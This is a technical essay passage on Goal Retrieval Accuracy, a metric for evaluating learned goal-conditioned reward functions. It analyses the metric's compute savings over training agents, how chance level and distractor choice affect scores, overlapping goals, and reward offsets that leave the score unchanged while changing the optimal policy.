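Edwards and colleagues propose adding random states from the maze to the training data to prevent "false positives" like the hallway rewards. They don't specify how the loss would change. A simple way would be to use a hallway picture as the impostor state sⱼ in the first term, with the command for blue as gᵢ. The loss would then push the hallway's reward under "blue" to at least 1 below the blue room's. The second term would not apply, because a hallway has no matching command. A random state may lie in the blue room, so someone would have to filter out such cases or accept some mistakes in the training data.

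Edwards and Isbell later took a different approach to the states between start and goal. In *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019), they learned values from recordings of experts, without any record of the experts' actions or rewards. A value estimates how promising a state is for reaching the goal, so it should rise as the goal gets closer. The order of the steps in an expert's run gives the learner information about intermediate states that matched pairs of goals and specifications leave out. They demonstrated the learned values on a maze, pouring liquid and picking up objects, and used the method to train agents in CoinRun, a video game environment.

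Edwards's dissertation, *Emulation and imitation via perceptual goal specifications* (2019), presents the work in sequence, from the hand-defined similarity of 2016 to the learned cross-domain reward, then learned values, and finally policies learned from observation.

### The two songs

The first song had five notes: a and b as whole notes, b and c as half notes, and d as a whole note. Agents trained on the guitar and sheet-music rewards both played it with high accuracy, measured as the percentage of correct notes at the end of an episode. The second song had six notes, with f as a whole note, then a, e, a and c as half notes, then e as a whole note. Both agents did worse on it, and the sheet-music agent learned a policy worse than random.

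If a note counts as correct only when both its key and its length are right, a random choice among the 14 options is correct about 7% of the time. Getting one note right out of six would give 17%. An agent that does worse than random on average must be getting almost no notes right.

Rewards for intermediate states can't explain this failure, because Edwards and colleagues gave the reward only at the end of the fourth bar. They did this to avoid positive loops, so the agent earned nothing for lingering over a half-finished song. Every rewarded state was a finished performance, like those in the matched pairs.

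The paper points out that the second song has more notes and that sheet music is probably harder to match with piano sound than a guitar recording is. There are at least three possible causes. The reward may have failed to recognise this song, since a GRA of 0.888 means it picked the wrong song in about one test case out of nine. It may have recognised the song but given a higher reward to some other performance. Or the reward may have been good enough, but the agent may have failed to find the right sequence among millions when its only feedback came at the end. The first two could be checked without more training, by computing the reward of the correct performance under several songs and the reward of several performances under the correct song, but the paper reports only the average score.

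Edwards and colleagues expected the agents to improve as GRA improved. The music results fit this loosely, because the guitar reward had the higher score and did better on the second song. But this compares only two rewards, whose scores differ by 0.016, and they did about equally well on the first song. In the maze, the scores of two rewards differed by only 0.006, yet one failed completely and the other succeeded.

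### How far the experiments reach

The most obvious limit is the small number of test goals. Two goals per task and two specifications per goal give eight combinations for the learned rewards, too few to estimate how often a reward with a high GRA will fail in training. The two maze goals also differed in maze layout and starting room. The agent had to get from the green room to the blue one in the first maze, and from the yellow room to the green one in the second. The hand-sign reward's trouble may have come from the letter B, the layout of the first maze, or the route from its starting room. Testing both goals in both mazes would have helped to separate these explanations.

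The goal specifications were also more uniform than those people would produce. All the speech samples came from three recordings with the pitch changed, so the test included no variation in speaker, accent or wording. A program generated the songs, sheet music and guitar sounds. Edwards and colleagues acknowledged this, explaining that they first wanted to find out whether the approach worked at all and planned to collect real examples later, perhaps through crowdsourcing. They expected this to require a method that learns from fewer pairs, and they had not examined how many pairs the current one needed.

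The paper doesn't specify the candidate set, so readers have to infer its size from the random scores. For music, a random score of 0.002 suggests a choice among roughly 500 songs. The 5,000 test pairs can't all have been separate candidates in the music test, because random choice would then have scored 0.0002.

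## What it saves compared with training an agent for every goal

Edwards and colleagues introduced Goal Retrieval Accuracy to save computation. Testing a reward with reinforcement learning can suffice, they wrote, but "it may be intractable to iterate over many goal instantiations". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The reward function has to work for many goals.
2. Training an agent on each goal is expensive.
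3. Scoring held-out states under every goal is cheap.
4. The score is a good enough guide to what trained agents would do.

The last premise is an empirical question, and if it is false the savings are worth little. The other three are mostly arithmetic.

The number of goals depends on the task. Nobody could train an agent for each of the nearly ten million songs in the music task, but the maze task has only three room colours, so training an agent for each is feasible. Even a few goals can require many training runs, though. Edwards and colleagues compared four rewards on two goals in each of two tasks, which takes at least 16 runs.

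### The price of a training run

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a reward function that scores robot videos against written instructions, and used it to teach robots new tasks. Each training run in simulation lasted 100,000 environment steps, where a step is one action by the agent. With eight tasks and three runs of each, testing one reward function took 24 runs and 2.4 million steps.

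They also trained a real two-armed robot for an hour, or about 50,000 steps, on each of five tasks. A person had to reset the scene between attempts. At an hour per goal, a test with 500 goals (about as many as the 2017 music test seems to have used) would take 500 hours for one reward function, without any repeats.

An hour of training per task is near the low end for a real robot. In the comparison in *Mulligan* (2026), systems in which a person steps in to correct the robot typically took one to two hours of online training per task. RL-100, which learns without such corrections, took 24.5 hours to learn to fold a towel and 31.5 hours to learn to juice oranges. Some systems need only minutes, but on tasks where the starting position hardly varies. Published times can also leave out a lot of the work. The one session that *Mulligan* timed in full lasted about 5.2 hours but produced only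 104 minutes of recorded robot movement, because the recordings left out resets, placing objects and pauses.

*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) counts two other burdens of running a robot: wear on its motors, and the attention a person must give whenever an attempt leaves the scene in a state the robot can't recover from.

Training an agent takes much less time in simulation than on real hardware. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained two simulated running robots for 8 million steps each on four processor cores, which took about 3.5 hours for one and 5 hours for the other. On real hardware, 8 million steps would take about 111 hours. A laboratory with 24 four-core machines could finish 24 of the simulated runs in an afternoon, so the argument for avoiding training to save time is far weaker for anyone with a fast simulator.

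One run per goal is rarely enough, because results vary from run to run. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the training process "inherently expensive and noisy", and adds that the evaluation of a reward may depend on the learning algorithm, the network and the amount of computation. Gleave and colleagues averaged over nine training runs to get a stable figure for each reward in their maze.

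### The price of a score table

Scoring takes little compute because the reward function in the 2017 paper encodes states and goals separately. For N states and M candidate goals, the test runs an encoder N + M times, once for each state and each goal, then computes N × M dot products to fill in the score table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a program can store the embeddings from separate encoders and reuse them.

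Scoring each of 5,000 test states against all 5,000 goal specifications takes 10,000 passes and 25 million dot products. The maze embeddings have 100 numbers each, so the dot products need 2.5 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. At four bytes per reward, the table of rewards fits in 100 megabytes.

With only 500 songs as candidates, the music test would need 5,500 passes and 2.5 million dot products. Adding one more song would require one more pass and 5,000 more dot products, whereas testing that song by training an agent would require another complete training run.

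Training an agent also uses the reward function heavily. An episode in the maze lasted 1,000 steps, and the program encoded a new state at each step to compute the reward. Ten episodes therefore took as many encoder passes as the entire 5,000-by-5,000 table. The 100 episodes between two checks of an agent's progress took ten times as many, not counting the computation for training the agent's own network.

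A test that avoids training an agent can still be slow. Gleave and colleagues compared several ways of measuring the distance between two reward functions without training an agent. One of them took 31 hours to produce a single set of comparisons on a very simple task, in which the agent moves along a line. Their preferred measure, EPIC, took less than two hours, and a rougher version of it took 17 seconds.

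### Models that read the state and the goal together

A vision-language model that takes the video and the instruction together loses much of this saving, because it has no separate encoders. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that in text search, this design can compare every word of the query with every word of the document, and so pick up things like negation that a single embedding often loses. But nothing can be stored for reuse, because how the model processes one input depends on the other. Every cell of the score table needs its own pass, so 5,000 states and 5,000 goals take 25 million passes instead of 10,000.

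One of the reward models in *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from camera images how far a robot has got with a written task. Each call takes about 0.36 seconds on one graphics processor. The table below applies that speed to 5,000 test states, with the calls made one after another.

| Candidate goals per state | Passes with separate encoders | Passes with a joint model | Time for the joint model |
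| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5,003 | 15,000 | 1.5 hours |
| 10, sampled from 5,000 | up to 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 hours |
| 500 | 5,500 | 2.5 million | 10 days |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 25 million | 104 days |

More processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Models that write out their reasoning are even slower. Another model by Wu and colleagues, which compares two images and explains its choice before answering, took about 7 seconds per call.

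The full table takes 25 million reward-model calls, one for each of 5,000 states under each of 5,000 goals. Wu and colleagues trained each robot policy for about 768,000 steps and called the reward model every ten steps, or about 76,800 calls per run. The table therefore uses as many calls as about 325 training runs. Training an agent for every goal would take about 15 times as many calls, but researchers usually train only a handful of agents, which takes fewer calls than the table.

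Scoring each state against only the correct goal and K sampled distractors reduces the number of calls to the reward function from N × M to N × (K + 1). With nine distractors, 25 million calls become 50,000, fewer than a single training run needs, although the choice of distractors affects the score. Testing 500 states instead of 5,000 also reduces the number of calls tenfold. The standard error of a score of 0.9 then rises from about 0.004 to 0.013, which is still precise enough to tell a good reward from a poor one.

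Some designs fall between the two extremes. The reward function of Zhang and colleagues uses one large network to encode the images, another to encode the instruction, and a small third network to combine the results. A program could run the large networks once per input and repeat only the small one for each pair. Zhang and colleagues computed such a table for 17 tasks that the reward function had not seen in training, pairing every video with every task's instruction. With five videos per task, the table has 85 × 17 = 1,445 rewards, and computing them did not require training an agent on any of the 17 tasks.

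### The cost of the test pairs

The arithmetic so far leaves out the work of making the matched pairs. In 2017 this took little work, because a program produced them. For real robots, somebody has to collect and label the examples. The test set of *RoboReward* contains 2,831 robot episodes, each with a progress score from 1 to 5, and a person watched every one to confirm that its score was right. If each episode took a minute, which is only a guess, the checking took about 47 hours, not counting rejected episodes.

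Labels have the advantage that they can be reused. *RoboReward* tested 22 models on the same episodes, which took about 62,000 model calls. Its tests on a real robot covered only two tasks and three sources of reward: a person and two of the models. Training on both tasks with all 22 models would have taken 44 runs, and a 23rd model would need two more. By contrast, testing a 23rd model on the labelled episodes requires no new labels. (That test measures the error in the progress score rather than goal retrieval, but the costs work in the same way.)

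Testing a reward function this way can still require training an agent, because the test states sometimes come from one. The 500 runs that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to score their rewards came from a policy at various stages of its training on the true reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy from scratch on each task to produce videos of successes, near misses and failures, then checked whether their reward function ranked the successes above the rest. Both tests needed this training only at the start, and scoring a new reward requires no further training.

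GRA is less demanding in this respect. It only needs states in which some goal has been achieved, and human demonstrations can provide those.

### One policy for many goals

One agent can now learn many goals at once, which is an obvious objection to the argument that goal retrieval accuracy saves training. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal specification as an input alongside the state, so a single training run can cover all the goals. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent on 200 simulated tasks, ranging from walking to arcade games, with a written instruction for each. The run took 10 million steps, an average of 50,000 per task. If one run can test a reward on 200 goals, avoiding 200 separate runs no longer seems like a good reason to use the metric.

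The number of reward functions matters too, although this objection is right about the number of goals. An agent learns from one reward function at a time, so each new candidate needs a new run. At 10 million steps per run, comparing 22 reward models would take 220 million steps. Zhang and colleagues managed 50,000 steps per hour on their robot, and at that rate even one run would take 200 hours.

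Testing a reward on a policy that has already learned the task is also unreliable. Some methods train a policy and a reward function together, and the policy can turn out well even though the reward is poor. Gleave and colleagues found this with two learned rewards in their maze. The policies trained alongside them earned average true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained from scratch on the same two rewards earned only −27.3 and −30.7. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied such failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* and concluded that researchers should retrain agents from scratch more often when evaluating rewards. Retraining adds to the computation a proper test needs, which makes a quick first check more attractive.

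A goal-conditioned policy also needs more training to do well on new goals. Obando-Ceron and colleagues held back 28 tasks from the initial training, then trained their agent for a further 200,000 steps on each, or 5.6 million steps in all. This raised its average normalised score on those tasks from 0.13 to 0.62.

A shared policy also makes it even harder to tell whether a failure comes from the reward or the learner. Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe how tasks can interfere with one another when one network learns them all, since an update that helps with one task may harm another. In the maze, training on the other rooms could stop the agent from learning to reach the blue one, however good the reward. Results also depend on the learning algorithm. In their comparison, a second algorithm trained on the same 28 tasks for the same number of steps reached 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the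 first. It did at least as well as the first on 11 of the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem on their real robot, where their reward didn't help when the policy started out confidently doing the wrong task. They attributed this to the training method, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, and to the time it takes to unlearn bad habits. Anyone judging the reward only by how the trained robot performed would have counted this failure against it.

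A control run can separate the two kinds of fault. If an agent learns the task from the true reward but not from the learned one, the fault is probably in the learned reward. Wu and colleagues ran such a control with a robot policy that succeeded 55.6% of the time before reinforcement learning. Its success rate was 58.9% after training on their best learned reward and 60.7% after training on the simulator's own reward, so even a perfect reward might not have added much more. But a control requires another run and a true reward, which is usually missing when people resort to learning one. In the real-robot tests of *RoboReward*, a person had to judge every episode of the control run.

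Someone choosing among many reward functions, or many versions of one, therefore saves the most, because they can discard the worst before training any agents. Someone who has only one reward function and already plans to train a goal-conditioned agent on it saves nothing, unless the score is bad enough to make them cancel the training.

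## How the candidate goals change the score

Using GRA to discard the worst reward functions makes sense only if their scores are comparable, which requires testing them on the same candidate goals. The scores depend on the number of distractors and how closely they resemble the correct goal, and some distractors may also be correct.

### Chance level

Edwards and colleagues report random scores of 0.342 for the maze and 0.002 for music, which imply three candidates in the maze and about 500 in music. The 500 is only an inference, since a score that rounds to 0.002 fits anything from 400 to 667 equally likely songs. If they measured the music score with 5,000 random picks, only about ten would have been right, and chance variation widens the range to roughly 270 to 1,040 songs.

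The maze figure is slightly above 1/3, which could be due to luck or to unequal numbers of colours. Suppose 40% of the states and commands are blue, 33% are green and 27% are yellow. A randomly drawn command then matches the state with probability 0.40² + 0.33² + 0.27² = 0.342. A reward function that ignored the state and always picked "blue" would score 0.40, so when some goals are more common than others, the baseline to beat is the frequency of the most common goal.

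Correcting for chance doesn't make the two tests comparable. If random picking counts as 0 and perfect picking as 1, the hand-sign reward's 0.98 becomes 0.97 and the guitar reward's 0.904 becomes 0.90. The hand-sign reward still looks better, even though its test included only two wrong goals and the guitar reward's test included about 499.

### Adding distractors

A simple model puts the two tests on the same scale. Suppose each distractor has the same probability p of getting a higher reward than the correct goal, independently of the others. The correct goal has to beat all n − 1 distractors, so

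GRA = (1 − p)^(n − 1).

Solving for p gives an error rate per distractor, which predicts the score for any other number of candidates. The table assumes 500 songs.

| Reward | GRA | Candidates | p | Predicted among 3 | Predicted among 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand sign | 0.98 | 3 | 0.010 | 0.98 | 0.006 |
| Speech | 0.986 | 3 | 0.007 | 0.986 | 0.03 |
| Guitar | 0.904 | 500 | 0.0002 | 0.9996 | 0.904 |
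| Sheet music | 0.888 | 500 | 0.00024 | 0.9995 | 0.888 |

On this model, the lower scores in the music test reflect much finer discrimination between goals. A distractor beats the correct goal about 50 times as often in the hand-sign test as in the guitar test. A reward function with the hand-sign reward's error rate would almost always be wrong when choosing among 500 goals. The number of songs is uncertain, but this hardly matters, since even 270 candidates would give the guitar reward a p below 0.0004. However, p depends on the goals as well as on the reward function, so the table doesn't show that the guitar network is better.

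### When some states are harder than others

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is an idealisation and can be badly wrong. If a reward function returns random numbers, each distractor beats the correct goal half the time, so the formula predicts a score of 0.5⁴⁹⁹ among 500 candidates, which is practically zero. The real score is 1/500. It is higher because all the comparisons within a row use the same reward for the correct goal, and if that reward happens to be high, it beats nearly every distractor at once.

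A better formula lets the difficulty vary from state to state. Let C be the probability that, in a given state, the correct goal outscores one randomly chosen wrong goal. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, show that

expected accuracy among n candidates = the average over all states of C^(n − 1).

For random rewards, C is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average score is exactly 1/n. The simpler formula is the special case where C equals 1 − p in every state.

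The special case in which every state is equally hard also gives the most pessimistic prediction of how adding goals affects the score. In that case, the hand-sign reward's score of 0.98 among three goals would fall to 0.006 among 500. But suppose its errors all came from 2% of states, in which the correct goal ranks below every distractor, while in the other 98% it ranks above them all. The score among 500 would then still be 0.98. A score of 0.98 among three goals is therefore compatible with any score from 0.006 to 0.98 among 500.

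The guitar reward's score among three songs is also uncertain. It would be between 0.904 and 0.9996, and the low end of that range is below the hand-sign reward's 0.98. The score would exceed 0.98 if, in the states the guitar reward got wrong, the correct song still typically ranked in about the top 55 of 500. That isn't a demanding condition, so the guitar reward probably does distinguish between goals more finely, but we would need the correct songs' ranks in those states to be sure.

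The full score table is enough to calculate the exact score for a smaller candidate set. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) gives a formula that averages over every possible smaller set. Suppose the correct goal in a row beats w of the n − 1 distractors. Its chance of winning in a random set of k candidates is the number of ways to choose k − 1 distractors from those w, divided by the number of ways to choose k − 1 from all n − 1.

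In the invented four-room table, the correct command beats all three distractors in three rows, and in the red room's row it beats two of the three. With three candidates, the red room has one chance in three, because "yellow" has to be the command left out. With two candidates, it has two chances in three. The same sixteen rewards therefore give these scores:

| Candidates | GRA | Chance level |
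| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

To compare a 500-song test with a three-colour test, a researcher can reduce the song test to three candidates without computing any new rewards.

Predicting the score for a larger set takes more assumptions. The theory of Zheng and colleagues assumes that the candidates are drawn at random from one population and that each candidate's score doesn't depend on the other candidates. A dot-product reward and a vision-language model that scores one instruction at a time both meet the second condition, but a model that is given the whole list and picks one instruction does not.

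Extrapolation can work well when the conditions hold. Slavutsky and Benjamini trained a small neural network to estimate C for each item, then used results on 100 or 500 simulated classes to predict accuracy on 2,000. The typical error was below five percentage points in almost every setting. But three colours are far too few to extrapolate from. Each state has only two distractors, so the estimate of C can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

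### Easy and hard distractors

Large candidate sets can also be easy. In the music test, for example, two random songs usually differ in nearly every bar, so a reward function could distinguish them using only part of each song.

Suppose the program that generated the songs filled each of the four bars at random from the 56 possibilities, and a reward function responded only to the first two bars. Another song would share those two bars with probability 1/56², or 1 in 3,136, so among 500 candidates there would usually be no such song. If ties were settled at random, this reward function would score 0.92, higher than either of the real ones. Nothing suggests that the guitar reward worked this way, but its score of 0.904 doesn't rule it out.

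Hard distractors would reveal the fault. There are 220 songs that differ from the correct one in exactly one bar. Half of them differ only in the third or fourth bar, so the imaginary reward function would give those 110 the same reward as the correct song. Its score would drop from 0.92 to 1/111, or about 0.009.

Sampling a few random distractors makes it practical to test slow vision-language models, but it also makes this problem worse. With nine random songs as distractors, a reward function that responds only to the first bar would score 0.92.

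In robot videos, the easiest cue is often which objects are in view. If only one candidate instruction mentions a cup and the video shows a cup, the reward function can pick the right instruction without using any information about what the robot did. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) developed a reward that scores videos against written instructions. They found that retrieval scores were a poor guide to how well their models followed a task, mainly because a model can match many captions to videos by the objects alone.

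They therefore built 19 test cases in simulation. In each case, every video starts from the same scene, but the robot reaches for a different object, and only one video fulfils the instruction. Different versions of their model had accuracies from 44.2% to 88.4%. This test ranks videos against a fixed instruction, which is the reverse of GRA, but a GRA test can apply the same principle by keeping the video fixed and offering instructions that each name a different object in the scene.

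On these cases, a reward function that embedded the video and the instruction separately and compared them by cosine similarity reached 60.0%, while one that processed them together reached 80.0% with the same training settings. Changing how training used failed runs narrowed the gap, with scores of 72.6% and 76.8% respectively. There are only 19 cases, so each is worth more than five percentage points and small differences mean little.

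In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) suspect a similar shortcut in one of their own designs, which used the probability that a vision-language model would produce the words of the instruction after seeing the video. That design worked less well than asking the model whether the robot had completed the task. They think that when the instruction is to peel an apple, an apple in view may make the word "apple" more probable even if the robot never peels it.

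### Generating near misses

Language models can now write hard distractors in large numbers. *RoboReward* takes a video of a robot succeeding at a task and generates other commands that the same video fulfils only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove deserves partial credit for the command to place the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did move the pepper, but no credit for the command to clean the pot.

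The process has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini describes the scene and the robot's actions from one frame per second of video.
2. It plans commands that deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the original command at 5. Each has to be strictly closer to success than the one before.
3. A smaller language model, Qwen3, writes the commands one at a time.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the set and sends it back if the scores are inconsistent.

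A command should be rated 3 or 4 only if it names the same main object as the original, so a model can't reject these commands just by checking which objects are present. It has to tell them apart by finer details, like those Robometer missed when it confused one drawer with another.

The original command and its near misses would make a good candidate set for GRA, but *RoboReward* instead measures the average error in a model's marks from 1 to 5. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose the correct marks for five commands are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that outputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 gives the right command the highest mark, even though its average error is 1.8. Another model that outputs 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 has an average error of only 0.4 but gives the highest mark to the wrong command.

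The choice of test examples also affected what the benchmark could measure. *RoboReward* trained three versions of a model, two of them without some of the artificial failures. These failures included the generated commands and successful videos cut short before the robot had finished.

| Training data | Average error, whole benchmark | Average error, natural robot runs only |
| --- | --- | --- |
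| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No generated commands or shortened videos | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The three versions score almost the same on natural runs, which include real failures, but the version without artificial failures scores much worse on the whole benchmark. Some of this gap is expected, because the same process produced both the training examples and many of the test examples.

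### When several goals are correct

Standard GRA marks one goal per state as correct. This suited the 2017 tasks, since a room has only one colour and two random songs are almost never identical. Robot instructions overlap much more. The real-robot tasks of Zhang and colleagues include "Open the red trash bin" and "Throw the banana away in the red trash bin". If the bin starts closed, a video of the robot throwing the banana away also shows it opening the bin, so both instructions match. Chen and colleagues' collection of robot videos includes "Group the cubes by color" for one robot and "Put the cubes of the same colors together" for another. If a tester put both instructions in one candidate set, a reward function could pick a good description and still be marked wrong.

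Image-caption labels can leave out many correct matches. The original labels used for *ECCV Caption* allowed only one photograph per caption and five captions per photograph. People then judged 43,200 photograph-caption pairs that models had ranked among their top five matches, and accepted 21,995, just over half.

Extra correct goals lower the score more as the candidate set grows. Suppose each of the other candidates has a 1% chance of also fitting the state, and a perfect reward function picks at random among the goals that fit. It would score 0.99 with three candidates, 0.91 with 20 and only 0.20 with 500. A tester who saw only the score couldn't tell this reward function from one that confuses goals that really are different.

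One remedy is to keep overlapping goals out of the candidate set. *RoboReward* instructs its language models not to write a command that is easier than the original or follows from it. It also bars commands already fulfilled in the starting scene. Without this second rule, "leave the pot on the stove" could count as a failure in the pepper video even though the pot never moved.

Another remedy is to have people check the errors. For the guitar reward, that means judging 480 picks rather than all 2.5 million entries in the table. But the tester has to check the errors of every reward function in the comparison. Otherwise, only the reward functions that were checked can gain points from corrections.

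### Tables of videos against instructions

Two recent robotics papers present score tables much like the one used to compute GRA, with videos as rows and instructions as columns, but neither reports how often the right instruction scores highest.

Zhang and colleagues judge their tables by eye. The correct pairs of video and instruction lie along the diagonal, and darker cells mean higher rewards. For the 17 unseen simulated tasks, they describe their reward function's table as the most "diagonal-heavy" of those they compared. They found the same for 20 training tasks in simulation, and for 5 new tasks and 15 training tasks on a real robot. Training had pushed the reward towards zero for mismatched videos and instructions, so the tables for new tasks test whether this generalises.

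A strong diagonal is not the same as a high GRA. If the correct instruction gets 0.52 in every row and all the others get 0.50, GRA is 1 but the diagonal is barely visible. If the correct instruction gets 0.80 in every row, one other gets 0.85 and the rest get 0, the diagonal stands out but GRA is 0. It would be easy to count the rows where the correct instruction scores highest, but the result would depend on the number of tasks in the table, since the chance level is 0.2 with 5 tasks and 0.05 with 20.

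The 17 tasks also mix easy and hard distractors. Closing a door is easy to tell from pushing a coffee cup, but harder to tell from locking the door. Similarly, two of the tasks involve sliding a plate in different directions. A separate score for groups of tasks that share an object would show whether the reward function recognises the action or only the object.

Chen and colleagues use a reward that needs no training of its own. They show a vision-language model a video, ask whether the robot completed the instruction, and take the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "True" as the reward. They added a table of 20 tasks because a reward could do well on tests of ordering by rising steadily through every successful video, even if it didn't depend on the instruction.

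The paper summarises the table by turning the rewards into positive weights and applying Sinkhorn normalisation, which rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. The diagonal mass is the average entry on the diagonal. A table with no information would have a diagonal mass of 1/20, or 0.05.

| Reward | Diagonal mass |
| --- | --- |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.420 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.376 |
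| Robometer-4B | 0.149 |

All three are well above 0.05, but a diagonal mass of 0.420 does not mean that the reward picked the right instruction 42% of the time. If the correct entry in every row is 0.42 and the rest is spread evenly, each wrong entry is about 0.03 and GRA on the normalised table is 1. If one wrong entry in every row is 0.43 instead, GRA is 0. The diagonal mass also depends on the scale of the rewards. Stretching the differences between rewards before converting them to weights can change it greatly without changing which entry is largest in any row, so the gap between Robometer and the other two may partly reflect scale.

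The normalisation can also hide errors that GRA would count. Take an invented table of weights for two videos:

| | Instruction A | Instruction B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video A | 4 | 8 |
| Video B | 1 | 8 |

Instruction B scores highest in both rows, so GRA is 0.5. Sinkhorn normalisation shrinks B's column because its weights are high for both videos. The correct entries become 0.67 and the wrong ones 0.33, so the correct instruction now scores highest in each row. The rewards therefore contain enough information to match the videos with their instructions, given the whole set. GRA is a stricter test because the raw rewards must rank the correct instruction first in each row without comparison to the other videos.

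Chen and colleagues also compared the raw rewards on 150 successful runs. The average was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006 for the answer "True", so the reward depends on the instruction. But the average over mismatched instructions can be low even if one of them regularly scores higher than the correct one. Instructions from other tasks may also be easy to reject because they name objects that aren't in the video.

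## What the score cannot see: how states compare under one goal

Choosing candidate goals carefully makes GRA a better test of whether a reward function distinguishes between goals. But GRA compares the rewards of different goals in one state, while an agent pursuing one goal compares the rewards of different states. A reward function can be perfect at either comparison and fail completely at the other.

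### Adding an amount to a state

Take any reward function R(s, g) and add an amount h(s) that depends only on the state:

R′(s, g) = R(s, g) + h(s).

Within a state, the gap between two goals stays the same, because h(s) cancels:

R′(s, g₁) − R′(s, g₂) = R(s, g₁) − R(s, g₂).

Every row of the score table keeps its order, so GRA is exactly the same whatever h(s) is.

The offset h(s) doesn't cancel when an agent with goal g compares states. It changes the reward gap between states s₁ and s₂ by h(s₁) − h(s₂), which can be any number. If one state's offset is larger than the biggest lead any other state has over it under any goal, and h is 0 everywhere else, that state has the highest reward under every goal.

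If we add 2 to every entry for the green room in the invented four-room table, that room gets 3.9, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.5 under the four commands, and no other room gets more than 2.4 under any of them. In a long episode with little discounting, the best policy is then to go to the green room whatever the command, but GRA is still 0.75.

A dot-product reward can easily contain such an offset, because it needs only one extra entry in each embedding, equal to h(s) for the state and 1 for every goal specification. The 2017 loss constrains the offset only in part. When it compares two goals in one state, the result doesn't depend on h(s). It also compares two states under one goal, which does constrain h(s), but only in states from matched pairs, so h(s) can take any value in the hallways.

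### Adding an amount to a goal

Now add an amount k(g) that depends only on the goal. If every episode lasts T steps, every policy for goal g collects the same extra return:

k(g) × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹).

The policy with the highest return is therefore the same as before, but GRA can fall sharply. Adding 2 to every entry under "green" gives green the highest value in all four rows, which lowers GRA to chance level. In general, a large enough k(g) for one goal reduces GRA to the share of test states that fulfil that goal.

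| Change to the four-room table | GRA | Goal-to-state retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Add 2 to the green room's row | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Add 2 to the "green" column | 0.25 | 0.50 |

So a high GRA is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good policy.

The argument about k(g) depends on episodes having a fixed length. If an episode instead ends when the agent enters the right room, a positive k(g) rewards the agent for delaying its entry. In the 2017 maze, every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so such an offset would have lowered GRA without changing the best policy for any room.

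### An offset that does no harm

Some additions that depend on the state leave the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a bonus for moving from state s to state s′ of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ is any function of the state. The agent receives the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, nearly all of these amounts cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for a run of T steps as

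G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term for the final state s_T approaches zero as the run gets longer. The starting state s₀ doesn't depend on the policy, so all policies gain or lose the same amount.

Suppose a hallway cell has a potential of 0.7, every other cell has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Stepping into the cell adds 0.63 to the reward. Each further step there subtracts 0.07, and the discounted losses from staying forever total 0.63, so the agent gains nothing. An offset h(s) of 0.7 in the same cell would add 0.7 at every step. With the potential, single moves around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total return by looping.

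Ng and colleagues also showed that, conversely, any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. In a connected maze where the agent can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one, h(s) has the safe form only if it is constant. Since h(s) adds the same reward for either choice, the two cells must have the same potential. This holds for every pair of neighbouring cells, so the potential is the same everywhere, and so is h(s). A constant is safe, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists constant shifts as a special case of potential-based shaping. For an agent with one goal, k(g) is such a constant.

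### A perfect score and a policy that stays in the hallway

Consider a reward function that picks the right command for every room, so its GRA is 1. The agent's command is "blue", and it starts in a hallway cell that pays 0.7 per step. The blue room pays 1 per step and lies ten unrewarded steps away. The episode doesn't end on arrival, and it is long enough to treat as endless. The returns are

staying: 0.7/(1 − γ)  going: γ¹⁰/(1 − γ).

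| Discount factor γ | Staying in the hallway | Going to the blue room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7 | 3.49 |
| 0.99 | 70 | 90.4 |

The two are equal when γ¹⁰ = 0.7, which gives a discount factor γ of about 0.965. The hallway fulfils no goal, so it has no correct answer and can't be one of GRA's test states. The GRA score is 1 in both cases.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward function changes which behavior is optimal. A perfect learning algorithm would keep the agent in the hallway, and more training would make this more certain.

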